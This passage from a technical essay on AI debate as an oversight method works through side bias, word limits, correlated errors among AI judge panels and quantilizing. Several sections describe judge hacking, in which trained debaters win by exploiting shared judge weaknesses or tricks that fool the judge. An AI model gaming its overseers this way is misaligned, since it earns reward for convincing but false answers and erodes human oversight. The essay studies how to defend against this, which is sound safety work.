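A developer whose measurements predict falling accuracy can change the debate before training. The right change depends on which term of the model causes the problem. For example, adding judges helps when the judge is noisy but makes verdicts worse when the truth advantage, d, is negative.

### Side bias and unequal skill

Side bias is the easiest problem to fix. Judging a simultaneous debate in both orders requires only one extra verdict, but debaters who take turns have to debate again in the other order.

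When the bias is large, averaging the log-odds of the two verdicts, as with a skill gap, works better than averaging the win probabilities. Suppose d is 1 and the favored position is worth 6. The true side wins 99.9% of the time from the favored position and 0.7% from the other, or 50.3% on average. Swapping makes the contest fair, but the debaters learn almost nothing from an average so close to even. The log-odds are 7 and −5, which average to 1, so the true side gets the 73% it would get from an unbiased judge.

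Swapping the speaking order backfires if the honest side wins only when it speaks last, because averaging the results of the two orders then hides that the debate is too short.

A proposer and a critic cannot swap roles, so the developer can instead use questions with known answers to measure the judge's lean towards critics, then subtract that lean from the judge's log-odds. In the earlier example, where a lean of 1 reduced accuracy to 60%, this correction would restore accuracy to 73%. The lean can grow during training, so the developer has to remeasure it at every checkpoint.

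Sharing weights between the debaters removes lasting skill gaps, but two copies of one model may also overlook the same flaws. A commenter on the post by Elasky and colleagues similarly worried that a critic from the judge's model family may miss the same errors as the judge. A different model might find more flaws, but the debaters would be somewhat less evenly matched. Suppose random skill gaps with a standard deviation of 1 reduce accuracy from 73% to 70%, but the new critic's objections raise d from 1 to 1.5. Accuracy is then 78%, so using the different model is worthwhile.

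### What a word limit leaves out

Length limits reduce both skill gaps and side bias, because a debater with less space has fewer ways to impress the judge. In Liu and colleagues' detective-story experiment, writing at greater length moved the vote by about 11 percentage points. This was the largest estimated effect of the four manipulations, though it was not significant on its own. Kenton and colleagues needed a word limit to stop their critic from winning almost every debate.

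A limit also restricts what an honest critic can explain. Suppose d is 1 and critics have unlimited space. A real objection lowers a false argument's convincingness by 2 points, and an invented one lowers a true argument's by the same amount, so the judge is right 73% of the time. Now suppose a strict limit reduces the effect of invented objections to 0.5 points. If the critic can describe the real flaw in a sentence, accuracy rises to 92%. If the flaw takes a page to explain, the real objection has no effect and accuracy falls to 62%.

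With these figures, the limit helps overall unless more than about 64% of debates depend on flaws that take a page to explain. But training may increase that share, because a proposer who gets caught making mistakes that are quick to explain has a reason to make ones that take longer. No published experiment seems to have measured how often a word limit prevents a critic from explaining a real flaw. A developer could estimate this by giving critics more space on a sample of questions with known answers and counting how many more mistakes the judge recognizes.

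The limit can also apply to each exchange instead of the whole debate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* studies recursive debates in which a long argument can be reduced to a short dispute, but only if the honest debater can find a stable argument.

### When more judges help

If a judge's errors are mostly fresh noise, the developer can collect several verdicts and take the majority. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, describes when this works. For 11 independent judges who are each right with probability p, the majority is right if at least six of them are. The probability of exactly k correct votes is

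C(11, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(11 − k)

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of 11. At p = 0.6, the probabilities for six to eleven correct votes are 22.1%, 23.6%, 17.7%, 8.9%, 2.7% and 0.4%, which add up to 75%. At p = 0.45, the total is only 37%. More judges move the verdict towards whichever answer a typical judge favors, so they make a negative truth advantage worse.

Average accuracy above 50% does not rule this out. Suppose judges are right 75% of the time on easy questions and 45% on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Average accuracy is 60%, as before, but a jury of 11 is right on 97% of the easy questions and 37% of the hard ones, or 67% overall. The jury raises average accuracy but lowers accuracy on the hard questions, where supervision is most needed.

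### Judges who make the same mistakes

The jury calculation assumes that judges err independently, which AI judges rarely do. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. They estimate that the ten provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. This matches the standard formula, in which n judges whose errors have a correlation of ρ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. At ρ = 0.21, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 4.8 independent judges.

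*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gives an even lower estimate, about 2.2 independent votes from nine judges. On one test of whether a sentence follows from another, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On a similar test, the best member beat the panel.

In other experiments, panels also added little. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, formed ten three-member juries from the five best of 16 small models. Voting added only 0.06 percentage points to an accuracy of about 89%, and letting judges criticize one another's verdicts lowered accuracy in every setup tested. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), no jury was significantly better than its best member. The paper also examines 83 confident errors by a judging model called Jev, and in 82 of them the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer.

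A jury's accuracy depends on more than the average correlation between its judges' errors. Suppose 11 judges are each 60% accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.21. If they all give the same verdict on 21% of questions and judge independently on the rest, the majority is right 72% of the time. If the same correlation instead makes them perform like three or four independent judges on every question, the majority is right only about 66% of the time. Hossain and colleagues also find that the better voting method depends on whether errors are shared by most judges or concentrated in a smaller group. They advise choosing the method on a small set of trusted examples before using it on new data.

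Averaging the judges' confidence can let one very confident judge outweigh the rest. If eight judges are 62% confident in the truth and a ninth is 99.9% confident in the false answer, the average log-odds favor the false answer. *RoPoLL* shows that a single corrupted judge can shift an ordinary average by any amount, and proposes a robust average that tolerates corruption in up to half of the jury. The robust average does not protect against a mistake that most of the judges share.

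A debater under optimization pressure can look for such mistakes. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues on theoretical grounds that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. Voudouris and colleagues predict that a larger jury will not help if its members share a bias. They also think it crucial to test juries on the worst claims a debater could find, not only on average ones.

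Carro and colleagues found that voting added little for AI judges, but their experiments offer some support for using different judges. When seven judges using different models discussed a debate, their accuracy rose from 58% to 64%. When the seven judges were copies of one model, accuracy went from 51% to 48%, which was not a significant change. But the judges in the mixed panels also had different personas, so the benefit may not come from the difference in models. Requiring three copies of one model to reach a consensus reduced accuracy from 49% to 44%.

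Nobody in that experiment had trained the debaters to beat the juries. Diversity makes judge hacking harder, but debaters trained to do it could still succeed. Suppose three independent judges each have a different weakness, d is 1, and exploiting a weakness adds 3 to the false side's score with that judge. With no exploitation, the majority is right 82% of the time. If the false side exploits one judge, the majority's accuracy falls to 58%, compared with 12% if that judge decided alone. If it exploits two judges in the same speech, the majority's accuracy falls to 17%.

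### Tolerating errors in unknown places

Developers can address a known systematic error directly. Liu and colleagues mention checklists, explicit decision criteria and training as proposed remedies for human judges. But debaters keep finding new errors, so a judge who learns to avoid one may still make the next. A champion debater, commenting on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, describes how competitors came to speak very quickly and misuse phrases such as "structural reasons" because judges rewarded it.

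In 2025, researchers proposed a protocol that tolerates a limited number of errors, even if nobody knows where they are. It builds on a theoretical version of debate in which the right verdict is the one a very long procedure would reach by asking people a huge number of questions. The procedure is too long to run in full, so two debaters argue about its result. The procedure can correct people's random errors by asking more questions, but if people are systematically wrong about some questions, it has to reach its conclusion through other questions.

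The proposal assumes that people are wrong about at most a small share, ε, of questions drawn from a particular distribution. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may mark up to a share ε of the questions, and whenever the debate relies on a marked question, he can replace people's answer with any other. With unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if she has an argument that survives any such set of errors.

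For example, suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can rewrite ten answers. Alice's claim depends on the majority of answers to 25 of these questions. If people answer 18 of them in her favor, Bob can reverse ten of those answers, and she loses 8 to 17. She needs at least 23 favorable answers to be safe.

This makes it harder to prove true statements, especially on narrow subjects. If only ten of the 1,000 questions concern contract law, Bob can rewrite all of them, and Alice may be unable to prove anything about contracts. A commenter on the proposal raised a version of this objection.

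The choice of distribution is a more serious problem. People may be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters can steer the debate towards that 1%. Measuring errors on the questions that debaters ask would avoid this, but people may be wrong about far more than 1% of those. The developer also has to choose ε without knowing all the right answers. The researchers suggest having larger teams of experts answer some questions more carefully, or raising ε until the debate stops being useful and then lowering it a little, though they admit that the second option isn't great.

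Another obstacle is that, in practice, Bob cannot list every question he would reject. The researchers suggest saving a copy of Bob before the debate and asking it whether it would reject each question as it comes up. They would test the copy on random questions to make sure it doesn't reject too many. Bob would still have to work out much of his strategy in advance, which could be very hard. The proposal is theoretical and includes no experiments.

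### Selecting less hard

If a developer cannot correct the judge's errors, limiting the optimization pressure can reduce how many of them debaters learn to exploit. The simplest way is to stop training when judge accuracy starts to fall on questions with known answers. This gives up some of the possible improvement, and it fails if accuracy peaks earlier on the questions that matter than on the test questions.

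Quantilizing is an alternative to best-of-n. The developer picks an argument at random from the top-scoring fraction, such as the top 10%, instead of keeping the highest-scoring one. With a 10% cutoff, no argument becomes more than ten times as likely as it was without selection. Suppose one argument in 10,000 contains a trick that fools the judge completely. Choosing the best of 10,000 arguments selects an argument with the trick about 63% of the time, while choosing at random from the top 10% selects one at most 0.1% of the time.

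The loss in accuracy depends on the tails of the judge's errors. The table shows how often the selected answer is true in the earlier case of a lone advocate with d = 1, where half of the candidate answers are true. The figures for the two random choices from the top assume a large pool of candidates.

| Selection | Normal errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 50% | 50% |
| Random choice from the top 10% | 81% | 79% |
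| Random choice from the top 1% | 90% | 69% |
| Best of 1,000 | 93% | 61% |
| Best of 1,000,000 | 98% | 51% |

A developer who does not know how heavy the tails of the judge's errors are can quantilize instead of taking the best of 1,000 arguments. This loses 12 percentage points if the errors are normal and gains 18 if they follow a power law. These calculations extend the model and are not published results. Quantilizing gives little protection against a common trick, because if 30% of ordinary arguments contain the trick, every argument in the top 10% may contain it.

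A 2026 experiment tested quantilizing in an improved version of the 2018 image game. The researchers divided each picture of a digit, a piece of clothing or an everyday object into 36 cells. A small image classifier acted as judge and saw four of the cells. In consultancy, one agent named a class, such as the digit 5, and chose all four cells. In debate, an opponent chose two of the four. The researchers varied the optimization pressure from choosing cells at random to making the best possible choice against that judge.

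With an untrained judge, which had learned only from random cells, consultants named the right class less often as pressure increased, with drops of 3 to 23 percentage points across six sets of images. Under full pressure, debate stayed close to its starting accuracy and beat consultancy by 5 to 23 points. But even at its best level of pressure, debate was at most 3 points better than choosing cells at random. The opponent therefore seems to have prevented judge hacking without adding much useful information.

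The best amount of pressure also depended on whose accuracy the researchers measured. On five of the six sets, the judge's own accuracy under consultancy was highest between 78% and 95% of the way to full pressure. The consultant's answers were about as accurate with no pressure as at any other level. A developer who chose the pressure that maximized judge accuracy would therefore have made the consultant's answers worse.

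Training the judge on the cells agents chose removed most of debate's advantage. On digits, when the judge did not know which class the agent had named, it was right 96% of the time under consultancy and at most 92% under debate. No version of debate clearly beat consultancy across the tests with trained judges. This suggests that a developer with enough questions with known answers should consider training the judge before adding an opponent. Images may be an unusually easy case, though, because a few random cells often reveal the right class, while a few random sentences from a book seldom answer a question about it.

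### An order for the decisions

The developer can make the cheaper measurements first and change the debate after each one.

1. Measure side bias by judging debates in both orders, because an uncorrected bias distorts the later estimates. If it is large, average the log-odds over the two orders. If the roles are fixed, subtract the measured lean and try a word limit.
2. Have the judge reread the same transcripts. If its verdicts often change, average them. If they rarely change, repeated readings won't help, and a panel is worthwhile only if its members make different mistakes on questions with known answers.
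3. Estimate d in even matches, separately for easy and hard questions. If it is negative on the hard ones, do not add judges. Give the judge a way to check claims, or a better-informed critic, and estimate d again.
4. Measure how much critics lower the judge's acceptance of wrong answers and of right ones. If right answers lose more, restrict the critic or improve the judge's ability to check it.
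5. Estimate k, the change in d for each unit of skill. If it is positive, begin training and repeat these measurements at each checkpoint. If it is negative, calculate the skill at which d would reach zero and plan to stop well before it. If the estimate is too uncertain to tell, collect more verdicts or start with a short run.
6. Before using best-of-n, compare how widely the judge's scores vary for true and false arguments. If false arguments vary more, or very high scores are often wrong, use a smaller n or choose at random from the top fraction.

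Agreement between judges can also mislead during training. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes testing for cases in which AI judges are likely to accept the same false claim, and checking those cases against evidence. A developer could withhold the reward in such cases until someone has checked the claim.

If d stays negative on the important questions after these changes, the developer should not train on the verdicts, because the rewards would favor false answers. The developer also should not train on them if no questions with known answers resemble the important ones, because it could not detect a negative d or tell when to stop. A model's own verdicts are an especially risky substitute for known answers. Zhou (2026) argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that self-play against a model's own judgments, without reference answers, rewards convincing answers over correct ones.

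A decision to train also stops being valid when the models change. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate at a given difference in Elo ratings, but all four did worse as the supervised system grew stronger. A developer who decides against training can still use debates to help people check individual answers, as long as d is positive for the current debaters and nobody rewards the debaters based on the verdicts.
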